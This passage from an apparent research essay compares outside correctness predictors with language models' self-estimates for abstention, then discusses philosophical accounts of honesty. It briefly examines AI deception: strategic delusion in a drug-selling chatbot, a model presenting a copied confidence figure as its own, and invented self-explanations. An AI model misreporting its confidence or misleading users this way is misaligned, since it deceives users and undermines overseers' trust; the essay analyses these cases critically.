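With a low penalty, the broad predictor withholds too many right answers. With a penalty of 9, even the answers that the narrow predictor doesn't flag are wrong too often (650 of 750 are right, or 87%), so the user does best to abstain on everything. A tie in AUROC therefore doesn't show that two estimators are interchangeable for abstention.

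### Combining two equally accurate predictors

Now suppose that $c$ is 3 and that a second predictor has the same record as the narrow one, flagging 250 answers, 200 of them wrong. Without abstention, the model scores 700 − 900 = −200. If the user abstains whenever the narrow predictor flags an answer, 650 right and 100 wrong answers remain, and the score is 650 − 300 = 350. The second predictor also gives 350. The accuracy-only view therefore seems to imply that the user needs only one of them.

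That depends on which answers they flag. Suppose that their flags are independent given correctness, meaning that among the wrong answers, a flag from one predictor makes a flag from the other no more likely, and the same among the right answers. Each predictor misses a third of the wrong answers, so both miss a ninth of them. If the user abstains when either predictor flags an answer, the expected numbers that remain are

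$$700\times\left(\tfrac{650}{700}\right)^2\approx 603.6\ \text{right}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 300\times\left(\tfrac{100}{300}\right)^2\approx 33.3\ \text{wrong}$$

for a score of about 504. If both predictors flag the same 250 answers, the second adds nothing and the score stays at 350. An intermediate case is more realistic, because hard questions tend to attract both flags. If the predictors share 160 of their 200 correct flags and 20 of their 50 false alarms, 620 right and 60 wrong answers remain, and the score is 440.

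So a user who already has a good outside predictor may still gain from a self-estimate that is no more accurate, because the two can make different mistakes. A second outside predictor with different mistakes would help just as much. The formula for $V$ still applies, with $S$ now standing for the pair of estimates.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) report a real tie of this kind in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They compared semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers to a question vary in meaning, with a probe trained on graded answers. On trivia questions, both signals predicted Gemma 3 4B's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.752, but the rank correlation between them was only 0.34.

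One reason they found for the difference was that Qwen3 4B often gave the same wrong answer every time, so its semantic entropy was 0, just as it was for many facts the model knew. The probe gave these zero-entropy questions a wide range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong answers. Combining the two signals generally worked better than using entropy alone, but on the hardest of the three question sets, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help keep errors to a chosen rate. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

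This is no evidence for privileged access, because semantic entropy requires only the model's sampled answers, which an outsider can collect too.

### Risk and coverage

People who deploy a model may find it easier to say how many errors they will tolerate than to put a number on how bad each one is. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the cut-off for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk too. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

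Xiao and colleagues compared such curves for Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU. At a risk of 5%, their generalized correctness model allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama's untrained self-estimate and 10.8% more than a predictor trained only on Llama's record.

Only the outsider had trained on graded answers, so the 30.0% is weak evidence on whether an insider beats an outsider. The 10.8% comes from the extra records of other models. The 30.0% still supports the irrelevance argument in practice, because a user who insisted on Llama's own judgment of its reliability would have got fewer answers at the same risk.

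A limit on risk differs from a penalty for each wrong answer because risk is an average, so a limit can permit doubtful answers if enough safe ones offset them. If 500 answers are each 99% likely to be right and another 200 are each 85% likely, 665 of the 700 should be right, and a 5% limit on risk permits them all. Scoring one point for a right answer and minus 19 for a wrong one also corresponds to a threshold of 95%. But under that rule, the first group should earn 495 − 95 = 400 points and the second should lose 400, so answering all 700 is no better than answering none.

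Strict limits also reveal weaknesses that an overall AUROC can miss. Phillips and colleagues chose cut-offs on one set of graded answers and checked the error rate on another. When Ministral 8B answered biomedical questions, the entropy-based methods could not keep risk below 15% while answering a useful share of the questions, because too many of the answers that looked safest were wrong. Methods that included the probe came much closer to their targets.

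Two measures can rank the same signals in different orders. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, the consistency of GPT-4.1-mini's repeated answers had a higher rank correlation with correctness than its stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21). But stated confidence had the better risk–coverage curve, with an area under the curve of 0.30 against 0.44 for consistency (lower is better). Both differences may be due to chance, since the test had only 50 questions. No single signal was reliable enough for abstention by itself, according to the paper.

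### When the questions or the model change

All these results assume that future questions will resemble the ones researchers used to test the estimator. The best arguments about abstention for the privileged-access view come from cases where that assumption fails.

Xiao and colleagues took the generalized model, which had trained only on MMLU, and applied it to Llama3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA.

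| Correctness estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B's self-estimate, untrained | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Outside predictor trained on TriviaQA results | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Generalized model trained on MMLU results | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same after recalibration with 5% of the TriviaQA results | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The generalized model ranked the new answers as well as a predictor that had trained on them, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. That error does not matter to a user who wants to answer the safest 60% of questions, because this requires only the ranking. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that any transformation that preserves the order of the estimates leaves selective accuracy unchanged. If wrong answers are penalized, however, the probabilities near the threshold must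 also be right. Giving an answer whose true probability is $p$ changes the expected score by $(1+c)(p-t)$, where $t$ is the threshold. If an estimate is 0.1 too high and the user therefore gives an answer whose true probability is below the threshold, the expected loss is at most 0.4 points when $c$ is 3 and at most 1 point when $c$ is 9.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. A sample of graded answers can correct the scores, and Xiao and colleagues needed only 5% of the new data, roughly 700 answers. Training one predictor on both MMLU and TriviaQA improved its ranking further, but for Llama3.1-8B it raised the expected calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.029 to 0.046, so training on more datasets does not remove the need to recalibrate.

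Changing the questions hurt the outside predictor's calibration, but the self-estimate was still worse on both measures. A probe on the target model might have done better, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that such probes generalized to new subjects, while a predictor given only an embedding of the question did not. But those probes were also trained on graded answers.

Retraining the target model is a harder test for an outside predictor. If a company trains its model on case law, a log from before the change will include many wrong answers about law, and a predictor that relies on that log will withhold answers that are now right. An old log still has some use, since the generalized model did well on two models it had never seen. But it succeeded largely by judging the answers with its own knowledge of the subject, which it could not do for facts that only the retrained model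 has learned.

A self-estimate might seem immune to this, because retraining changes the estimate along with the answers. But nothing guarantees that the two change together. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for right answers and gives it nothing for wrong ones, which is the benchmark with $c=0$ again. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, say that such training often makes a model's calibration worse and increases its wrong answers on other kinds of problem. Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and to reward it with

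$$R=Y-(q-Y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore gains both from finding answers that are more likely to be right and from stating its chances accurately. The same penalty could train an outside predictor on the same grades, since $q$ doesn't have to come from the model that answered. Having the model estimate its own chances is more practical in that a company can update the answers and the estimates in a single training run. Binder and colleagues have tested the separate question of whether a model's self-predictions follow a change in its behaviour without such training.

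### When there is no graded record

Outside predictors do not always need a log. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) run the target model's answer through a second model and measure how low a probability the second model assigns to each word. In their example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942, with high confidence, as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as doubtful. The method requires no grades or training, only a single pass through the second model.

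On MMLU, the second model's surprise predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the target model's own token probabilities, and did better in 12 of 15 pairings. The largest contrast the paper highlights is for OLMo-7B, whose own entropy was no better than guessing (0.503), while Qwen's surprise reached 0.896. On TriviaQA, the target model's own surprise sometimes predicted errors better. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's surprise at its own answer scored 0.810, while the much larger Qwen's scored 0.688.

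Gorbett and Jana claim that signals from the target model's own probabilities cannot expose confident errors, because a model that is confidently wrong has low entropy by definition. That holds for entropy, but other information inside the model can reveal some of these errors. The probe in the study by Phillips and colleagues separated some wrong answers from right ones at zero entropy, though it had to be trained on graded answers.

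Both sides have a further problem when there is no record of graded answers. Surprise is not a probability, so at a penalty of 3, nobody can tell which level of surprise corresponds to a 75% chance of being right without grading some answers. A model that says "60%" at least uses the right scale, but checking whether it is right 60% of the time when it says so also requires grades. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* partly addresses this by training a confidence estimator on ungraded questions, and the estimator had the best selective accuracy of the methods compared. Checking its calibration on a new kind of question would still require someone who knows the answers.

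### In the middle of a task

AI agents work through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, so they need estimates of their reliability before there is an answer to judge. An outside predictor with a log of finished tasks may have little to compare with a half-finished search, while the agent is already in the state being assessed.

An agent's state partway through a task may not yet carry much information about how the task will end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' stated confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the steps. Confidence rose by 15 points at the end of tasks that succeeded and fell by 6 on those that failed. The two groups diverged late in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The paper attributes this to agents often switching from one line of search to another, so their early confidence is about a line they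 may soon drop. An agent could therefore report its current confidence perfectly and still tell the user little about the outcome.

How much an early estimate matters depends on what the user can still undo. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses $c = 3$. An agent halfway through a task has a 60% chance of success, and finishing will take effort worth another 0.2 points. If it must give whatever answer it reaches, continuing is worth 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.2 = −0.8, so it should stop. If it can abstain at the end and will know by then whether it has succeeded, continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. In that case a late estimate is enough, and an early one would have led the agent to give up too soon. Early estimates matter more when a step can't be reversed, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

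*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) extends P(IK), the estimate a model makes before answering, to tasks of this kind. One agent estimates the probability that another will succeed, given the task description, a partial record of the work or a proposed solution. Both run on the same underlying model but may have different instructions and information, so the estimate is partly a self-assessment and partly a prediction from outside. The estimates were overconfident.

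Computing time may favour the inside route. Xiao and colleagues' predictor takes about an eighth of a second per question, which is trivial for one exam answer but adds up if another model has to reread a long transcript after every step. A probe on the agent's own activations avoids that rereading. This is a reason to prefer an inside signal when it is as accurate as an outside one, but a fast enough outside predictor would remove that advantage.

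### What "accurate" has to cover

A defender of the accuracy-only view can accept all these cases. In each of them, one estimator turns out to be less accurate than another once conditions change. Let $e$ stand for a situation in which people will use the estimate, such as an updated model or a new subject, let $w_e$ be the share of questions that arise in it, and let $V_e$ be the expected score there. The quantity that matters is

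$$\bar V=\sum_e w_e V_e$$

In the worked example, the self-estimate and the outside predictor are equally accurate on the old questions, each earning 350 points per 1,000, but an update to the model could make them unequal. Suppose the model is still right on 70% of questions after the update, but the outside predictor now flags 250 of every 1,000 at random. The system then answers the other 750, gets 525 right and 225 wrong, and scores −150. If a tenth of all questions come after the update and before anyone notices the problem, the outside predictor averages 300 points per 1,000, while a self-estimate that works as well as before still averages 350.

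This reply could make the view empty if its defenders relabelled every advantage of self-knowledge as accuracy in some situation. But the view still implies that if two estimators would do equally well in every situation where people will use them, nobody deciding when a model should abstain has a reason to prefer the one that comes from inside the model. Apart from differences in cost, I find no counterexample among the cases above.

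The cases do refute the advice to treat a tie between two estimators on one test set as final. Nobody can measure $V_e$ for an update that hasn't happened, so people have to predict it from how each estimator works. Even if a thermometer outside the window and a table of average temperatures had been equally accurate all summer, the householder would be right to trust the thermometer in a freak frost. The source of an estimate matters here as evidence of future accuracy.

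For current models that evidence is weak, because their self-estimates are unreliable. On TriviaQA, Llama's untrained self-estimate was less accurate than an outside predictor that had been given no trivia results, and ordinary reinforcement learning can worsen a model's calibration while improving its answers. Grading a few hundred answers after each update is a better safeguard than trusting either the model or the outside predictor. When nobody can grade the answers, people have to choose between the two without knowing how accurate either one is.

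## Must a model know its own mind to be honest?

When nobody can grade a model's answers, people can still want it to say what it takes to be true. That is a demand for honesty, which differs from accuracy. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define honesty alongside two related properties. For every statement $S$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Truthful:}\quad &\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S)\\ \text{Undeluded:}\quad &\text{believes}(S)\Rightarrow\text{true}(S)\\ \text{Honest:}\quad &\text{states}(S)\Rightarrow\text{believes}(S)\end{aligned}$$

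An honest and undeluded system is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But if the target model wrongly believes the rodeo hall of fame is in Utah, it is honest but wrong when it says "Utah". If it says "Idaho" to mislead someone, its answer is true but dishonest. A system that never says anything is perfectly honest and truthful, so developers also have to aim for one that is informative.

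Evans and colleagues think that complete honesty may be achievable, whereas any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong. They still recommend standards of truthfulness over standards of honesty. Anyone can check an answer such as "Idaho" against an encyclopedia, but checking honesty requires finding out what the system believes, and a developer could make this very hard. A rule that enforces only honesty also has a loophole, which they call strategic delusion. Suppose a drug company's chatbot sells more when it says a drug has no side effects. Training that rewards both sales and honesty could lead the chatbot to believe the claim even if it is false, and the chatbot would then pass every honesty check.

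Their proposed standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognized as such. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, not on why it made the statement. Suppose the target model had an estimate of 60% available and answered "It's Idaho", without qualification, to a user who needed near certainty. That answer could be negligent whether the estimate came from the model's own state or from the outside predictor. Truthfulness in this sense therefore gives no reason to care where a correctness estimate comes from.

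Evans and colleagues add that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest. This is plausible if the system states its own beliefs. But a developer could attach a fact-checker that replaces the model's false answers with true ones, and the combined system would then be truthful even where the model believes something else.

### Honesty as self-knowledge

Other researchers make self-knowledge part of the definition. Li and colleagues trace this to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others, which counted a model's awareness of its own knowledge and internal state as part of honesty. Their own survey requires an honest model to have both self-knowledge, meaning that it recognizes what it knows and what it doesn't, and self-expression, meaning that it faithfully puts what it knows into words. A model that believes the answer is "Utah" on thin evidence and states it without qualification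 is honest by the definition in *Truthful AI* but not by the survey's, because it failed to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

The usual tests of self-knowledge require less than this definition does. According to the survey, researchers check whether a model declines questions it can't answer, whether its confidence is calibrated, and whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. All of these tests compare the model's words with facts about questions and answers. A model that copied an outside predictor's figures would do as well as the predictor on the last two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the same criticism of the early studies, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues. Those studies measured the accuracy of self-reports without separating direct access to an internal state from an inference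 about it.

Some benchmarks require even less. HoneSet contains 930 requests that a language model can't properly fulfil by itself, such as showing the films currently most watched on Netflix. Its "honesty rate" is the share of these requests that a model declines, so a program that declined everything would score 100%. The Idk benchmark is better tailored to the model under test. It samples several of the model's answers to each question and counts the question as known if enough of them are right. But an outside predictor with the same samples could sort the questions equally well.

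### Statements about the world and about the speaker

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is a statement about Australia. For a model to make it honestly, the definition in *Truthful AI* requires only that the model believe it. The model needs no opinion about what it believes. "I am 60% sure that it's Idaho" is a statement about the speaker, and when we put it into the same definition, the condition changes:

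$$\begin{aligned}\text{states}(\text{Canberra is the capital})&\Rightarrow\text{believes}(\text{Canberra is the capital})\\ \text{states}(\text{my confidence is }0.6)&\Rightarrow\text{believes}(\text{my confidence is }0.6)\end{aligned}$$

Only the second line requires the model to have a belief about its own state. So a model that made only plain assertions could be completely honest without any self-knowledge.

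A confidence report can describe either the speaker's confidence or the chance that something is true, and the wording doesn't always show which. "There's a 60% chance that it's Idaho" doesn't mention the speaker, but people often say "I'm 60% sure" to mean the same thing. Different evidence would prove each claim wrong. If someone says "I'm 60% sure" and then happily stakes nine dollars to win one on Idaho, she has misdescribed her confidence, since that bet makes sense only if she is at least 90% sure. Her bet doesn't show whether there really is a 60% chance that it's Idaho.

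Self-knowledge can matter even to a plain assertion, however. *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran, 2005) describes a man who has a repressed belief that he is a coward but takes himself to believe no such thing. If he tells someone, for reasons of his own, that he is a coward, he is insincere even though he happens to say what he believes. On Moran's account, sincere people say what they take themselves to believe, and they can be mistaken about their own minds.

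The man's statement is honest by the formula in *Truthful AI*, because he believes what he states. A model could be in a similar position, with its statement matching its belief only by coincidence. Suppose its internal state favours Idaho, but it writes "Idaho" only because the user suggested it, and would have written "Utah" if the user had suggested that.

### Following a rule and conforming to it

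A driver whose old car can't go faster than 50 miles an hour conforms to a speed limit of 60 without following it, because the limit plays no part in how she drives. Marcus and Schwenkler (2018), in *Assertion and transparent self-knowledge*, apply this distinction to honesty. They hold that an honest speaker must follow the norm "Assert that p only if you believe that p", not merely conform to it.

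The argument then turns to self-knowledge. To follow a norm that applies only under a condition, a speaker has to act in light of whether the condition holds. Here the condition is that she believes $p$, so she must know whether she does. Marcus and Schwenkler then argue, by considering cases, that she can't get this knowledge by observing herself, by inference or by any other way of detecting her state. They call the knowledge she needs transparent self-knowledge, as opposed to empirical self-knowledge.

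If they are right, the argument rules out internal scanners as well as outside predictors. A model that scanned its own beliefs with perfect reliability would still only be detecting them, so it would lack what honesty requires, just as a model that relied on a log of its past answers would.

In a later book, Marcus extended the argument from honesty to belief itself. He argues that someone believes $p$ only if she can assert it honestly. To do that, she must be able to avow the belief, which requires knowing that she has it. So anyone who believes something also knows that she believes it. Adam Leite objected with the case of a woman who says she believes a man is reliable but admits that his charm may have influenced her. She has a belief that she can't honestly assert outright. In *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*, Marcus answers that this is only a "weak belief", like a hunch or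 an educated guess. By "belief" he means a state that leaves no room for doubt.

That reply means the argument doesn't cover the 60% case. A model with 0.6 confidence in Idaho doesn't believe "Idaho" in Marcus's sense. At most it believes that Idaho is likely. The argument might still apply to the plain assertion "It's probably Idaho", but it does little to explain how a model should know whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.7.

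Shaw (2024), in *Marcus on self‐conscious knowledge of belief*, disputes the step from avowal to knowledge. He argues that even if a person must know of her belief when she avows it, she might at other times have the belief, and be able to avow it, without knowing of it. Similarly, nobody can intentionally ride a particular bike without being aware of it, but someone who loses track of the bike keeps the ability to ride it. Marcus replies that acting on a fact is unlike using an object. If I don't know that a button makes it rain, I can press it, but I can't press it *because* it makes rain. He concedes that this shows only that the person must know or believe the fact, and he relies on a separate argument to show that she must know it.

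Marcus's account also affects what counts as withholding a belief. The small chat models' token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than the near-maximum percentages they give. If such a model lacks the ability to put its doubts into words, then on his account those doubts are not beliefs, and leaving them out isn't dishonest. But he allows that something can block an ability without destroying it, as when a surgeon has no instruments. He uses this to distinguish repressed beliefs, which a person was once aware of and pushed away, from biases she never knew she had. If a model could state its doubts until further training taught it to sound certain, it would resemble the person with the repressed belief.

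### Looking at the world instead

The most direct reply to Marcus and Schwenkler is that an honest speaker can follow a different rule, "Assert that $p$ only if $p$." To follow it, she considers whether the hall of fame is in Idaho, and says so only if she concludes that it is. If she concludes that it is, she also believes it, so by trying to say only what is true, she says only what she believes, without having to ask what she believes. A three-year-old who says there is a dog in the garden seems to be honest in this way, though she may not yet have the concept of a belief.

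Moran quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held a similar view. To be sincere, I normally don't need to make a special effort to find out what I believe, because I am confronted with my belief "as what I would spontaneously assert". Insincerity does take effort, because a liar has to choose something other than the sentence that comes naturally.

Marcus and Schwenkler could answer that this is the transparent self-knowledge they had in mind. The dispute is then about whether attending to the world gives a speaker knowledge of her belief or lets her do without it. Byrne's rule, which moves from "$p$" to "I believe that $p$", is meant to explain how it could give her that knowledge. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a discussion of Byrne's book, accepts that someone who recognizes the premise as true will plausibly reach a true conclusion, but calls the inference "epistemically terrible".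 The fact that it is raining in Lima, for example, is hardly evidence that I believe it is.

This objection doesn't affect plain assertions, because a speaker who says "It's Idaho" states only the premise. It does matter for "I am 60% sure", because there she draws a conclusion about herself.

Other philosophers hold that empirical justification supports our knowledge of our own attitudes, a view Gertler (2018) defends in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*. The philosopher Gregory argues that making a sincere assertion feels different from making an insincere one, and that this feeling justifies the speaker in ascribing the belief to herself. On his account, the knowledge comes from the honest assertion, so it can't be a condition of asserting honestly. The account is of little use for language models unless asserting things feels like something to them.

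A developer could train a model so that its statements depend on its beliefs, and keep matching them when the beliefs change or a user pushes for a different answer. The model might not follow a norm in Marcus and Schwenkler's sense, but it wouldn't be conforming to one by luck either. They may be right that we admire more than this in an honest person, but reliable conformity is all a user needs to find out what a model has concluded about the hall of fame.

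### Four ways to say 60%

Suppose four speakers all give 60% for "Idaho". To rule out differences in accuracy, suppose also that, for each speaker, 60% of the answers given this figure are right.

In the simplest case, the model has 0.6 confidence that the answer is Idaho, and this confidence causes it to say "I am 60% sure". The sentence is true, honest and not misleading. It would still be true and honest if such answers were right only 40% of the time.

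A strict reading of the definition in *Truthful AI* requires a model that says "I am 60% sure" to believe that its confidence is 0.6. But a model might state its confidence without forming any belief about it, and it would be odd to call that dishonest. A better reading treats "I am 60% sure" as expressing a confidence, just as "It's Idaho" expresses a belief. An honest report then requires the model to have a matching confidence, but not a belief about that confidence.

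Next, suppose that the model reads in a log that it got 60 of 100 similar questions right, infers that it is 60% sure, and says so. A doctor who knows that 60% of her first diagnoses of a certain rash hold up may properly be 60% sure of her latest one in the same way. The model's statement is true if the inference changes its confidence, so that it would now abstain when the user wants only answers it is at least 75% sure of. If it goes on acting as if it were 90% sure, the statement is false, but it may still be honest, because the model may sincerely have drawn the wrong conclusion about itself. The model could avoid misunderstanding by saying "I get about 60% of questions like this right."

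In another case, the model receives the outside predictor's figure and writes "I am 60% sure." This too can be honest. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 60% chance of rain becomes 60% sure of rain and can say so. But if the model merely copies the number while its own confidence in Idaho stays at 0.9, it gives a good estimate of correctness and a false report about itself. The report is dishonest on either reading of the definition, because the model has no confidence or belief that matches it.

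Finally, the predictor can output the estimate as its own, as in "The target model has a 60% chance of being right about this." The estimate is good and its source is clear. But it isn't evidence about the target model's honesty, just as the accuracy of an article about a politician isn't evidence about the politician's honesty.

| Who speaks, and how | True? | Honest? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
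| Model reports its own confidence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model infers 60% from its record | If its confidence becomes 60% | Yes, if it accepts the inference | Slightly, if it doesn't mention the record |
| Model copies the predictor's figure as "I am 60% sure" without adopting it | Only by luck | No | Yes |
| Predictor speaks in its own voice | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, if it can be honest at all | No |

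No test of calibration or ranking can detect a model that reports an outside predictor's confidence in place of its own. Suppose that the model, from its own state, would give 0.9 to 50 answers, 45 of them right, and 0.3 to another 50, 15 of them right. The predictor also gives 0.9 to 50 answers and 0.3 to 50, with the same number right in each group, but it disagrees with the model about 30 answers. For 15 of these, the model's confidence is 0.9 and the predictor's is 0.3; for the other 15, the reverse is true. If the model copies the predictor, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.81, the same as if it had reported its own confidence. But 30 of its 100 reports misstate its own confidence by 60 percentage points.

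Copying can also cost the user something. Imagine that half of all answers of this kind are right, and that the user consults both the predictor and the model. Each says 60%. If the two estimates are independent given correctness, each raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so together they raise them to

$$1.5\times 1.5 = 2.25,\qquad\text{a probability of}\quad \frac{2.25}{3.25}\approx 0.69$$

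With a penalty of 2 points for a wrong answer, the threshold for accepting is 2/3, so she accepts "Idaho". But if the model copied its figure from the predictor, she has counted one estimate twice, and the true chance is still 60%. Her expected score is then $0.6-2\times 0.4=-0.2$. She would have done better to abstain, but she took the word "I" to mean that the model had made its own estimate. If the output had been "The predictor gives this 60%", she would have known not to count the figure again.

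One account of assertion would excuse some of what the copying model says, but not its claims about its own confidence. *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* argues that a speaker who informs someone need not believe what she says, but must help her audience believe what she thinks they are warranted in believing, given their own situation. A model that passes on "There's a 60% chance that it's Idaho" meets this requirement, even if its own state favours Idaho much more strongly. "I am 60% sure" doesn't meet it, because the user has no warrant for believing that about the model.

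### What a listener gets from being told

If the predictor is honest about its source and as accurate as the model, the user may wonder why she would want to hear from the model at all. Moran addresses the same question about people. He begins with the ancient philosopher Plotinus, who imagined souls in heaven that don't need speech because each sees directly what the others think. If sincere speech served only to reveal the speaker's beliefs, a reliable view of those beliefs would be just as good or better. A perfect probe would give researchers roughly this view of a model.

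Moran thinks this leaves something out. When someone plainly looks sorry, the person he has hurt may still want an apology, even though it would be no better evidence of his remorse. By apologizing, he acknowledges what he feels and takes responsibility for it. Telling someone a fact is similar. A speaker who says "It's Idaho" offers her word as a reason to believe it and commits to explaining or defending it if asked. When other people infer her beliefs from her behaviour, she makes no such offer, and she may not even know she has those beliefs.

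If the user asks "Why only 60%?" about the rodeo answer, a model that reports its own confidence might reply that it is unsure whether it has confused two halls of fame, while the predictor can only describe how the model did on similar questions. But the model's reply is useful only if it is true, and models can invent such explanations, as Gemini did when it described reading its elephant poem aloud. Moran himself says that if people were typically wrong about their own beliefs, we would probably have no practice of telling each other things. Many current models are in a similar position with their confidence, so their sincerity, if they have it, isn't yet worth much.

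### Model and predictor as one system

A defender of the copying model could reply that "I" refers to the whole product the user is talking to, not just the model that answers. The product may also contain a predictor that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and software that connects the two. On that reading, the 60% comes from inside the product and isn't copied from another system.

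Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who says something that she believes but that other employees know to be false. She hasn't lied, but we might say that the company has. Evans and colleagues expect future AI systems to have many such parts with no clear boundaries between them, which is one reason they prefer standards of truthfulness. Such a standard lets us hold the company accountable for a falsehood without settling which part believed what.

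The reply works for some products. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict what it does when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations causing its behaviour. If the product abstains when a user demands 75% confidence, checks the answer when a mistake would have serious consequences and plans for the possibility that Idaho is wrong, all because of the predictor's 60% estimate, then a confidence of 0.6 is a fair description of the product and "I am 60% sure" is true of it.

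If the figure affects nothing except the sentence that reports it, the reply fails. Suppose the product displays "I am 60% sure" and then, acting as the user's travel agent, buys a non-refundable ticket to Idaho without checking further. Its behaviour fits a confidence near 100%. Treating the parts as one larger system doesn't make the 60% that system's confidence, just as a company doesn't doubt its accounts merely because an auditor it ignores doubts them.

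So the one-system reply defends the predictor by treating it as part of the speaker. This does little to support the accuracy-only view, because nobody disputed the predictor's accuracy, and the product is honest only if its report fits the state it acts on. It also does little to support the privileged-access view, because a separate program that never reads the answering model's activations can compute the confidence.

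### Better access, a special route or a causal link

Honesty doesn't require better access to your own beliefs than anyone else has. If someone invented a scanner that read people's beliefs as reliably as they know them, nobody would become less honest. Winokur (2022) lists several philosophers, including Carruthers, who deny that people's knowledge of their own beliefs is special and put it on a par with their knowledge of other minds. These philosophers may be wrong, but their view surely doesn't commit them to saying that nobody is honest. Song and colleagues' proposed definition of introspection requires a process more reliable than any available to a third party, so it is too demanding as a condition of honesty.

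Marcus and Schwenkler do require a special route, since they rule out detection and inference. The model that learns from its log makes this requirement hard to accept. If it adopts the 60%, acts on it and says where it came from, the user has no grounds for complaint. The doctor who consults her own record has done nothing wrong either. A special route may be part of making up one's mind about Idaho, but not every honest report of confidence requires it.

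Some causal link does seem necessary, or at least some dependence of the report on the state. Without it, a model's words match its confidence by luck, as in the case where it repeats whatever the user suggests. But the link has to be of the right kind. A liar who says "Utah" because he believes it is Idaho also makes a statement that depends on his belief. What honesty needs is that the words would have been different if the belief had been different, and different in a way that kept the two in agreement:

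$$\text{if the confidence were } x,\ \text{the report would be } x$$

for every $x$ the model might have, and for users who would like to hear something else. The rule allows for rounding, and for a model that declines to give a figure. A report that meets this condition is grounded, and experiments that change a model's internal state can test for it.

Strategic delusion also meets the condition. If training has led a chatbot to believe that the drug is harmless, it will say so, and it would say otherwise if it believed otherwise. The fault is in how it acquired the belief. Grounded reports therefore don't protect people against a developer who shapes what the model believes, and people who rely on the chatbot still need someone to check the drug.

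### Whether models believe or assert anything

All this assumes that a model has beliefs to be honest about, which many philosophers doubt. Williams and colleagues give the standard definition of a lie as a false assertion that the speaker doesn't believe. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, with or without making a statement. On these definitions, a system needs beliefs to lie and intentions to deceive, and it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have either.

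The doubts about belief began with studies that used probes to find directions in a model's activations that separated true sentences from false ones. Some researchers said they had extracted the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that some of these probes failed on new kinds of sentence. They also argued that information inside a system is not a belief unless the system uses it in ways that suit its content. They have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a model's representations can meet to different degrees.

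Confidence does fairly well by the criterion of use. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations towards low confidence, it abstained far more often, as a model with low confidence should. But this result covers only one kind of behaviour in one model. A richer state would also affect how the model bets, what it looks up and which plans it makes, and a model's confidence could affect some of these but not others. If belief comes in degrees, honesty presumably does too, so whether a model is honest may have no yes-or-no answer.

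The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an assertion presents a content as true, whether or not the speaker believes it. On that view, a model could make assertions even if it believed nothing. Moran agrees that people sometimes assert without believing. For example, a student in a history exam outlines the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, though he is unconvinced. He misleads nobody, because the teacher only wants to know whether he has understood the lectures.

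A language model may be more like this student than like a witness. It has learned from what other people wrote, and "Idaho" may be its account of what those texts contain. The student doesn't mislead his teacher, because the teacher knows what kind of exercise it is. But a person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually takes the reply as advice, and will read "I am 60% sure" as the chatbot's own judgement.

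Some authors avoid the problem by defining lying without reference to beliefs or intentions. Evans and colleagues call a false statement by an AI system a "lie" if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. People can apply this definition to systems they don't understand. But Williams and colleagues point out that those who hope to catch deception by looking inside a model still need a definition that involves beliefs or intentions, since their detector looks for a mismatch between what the model says and some internal state.

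If current models have no beliefs, neither self-estimates nor outside predictions can make them honest, and we can ask only that they be truthful and calibrated. A company would still mislead its customers by displaying "I am 60% sure" when its model had no part in producing the number, because they would get a false idea of what they are relying on. The company certainly has beliefs and intentions, so it can be held responsible for misleading them.

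## Do models' self-reports come from the states they describe?

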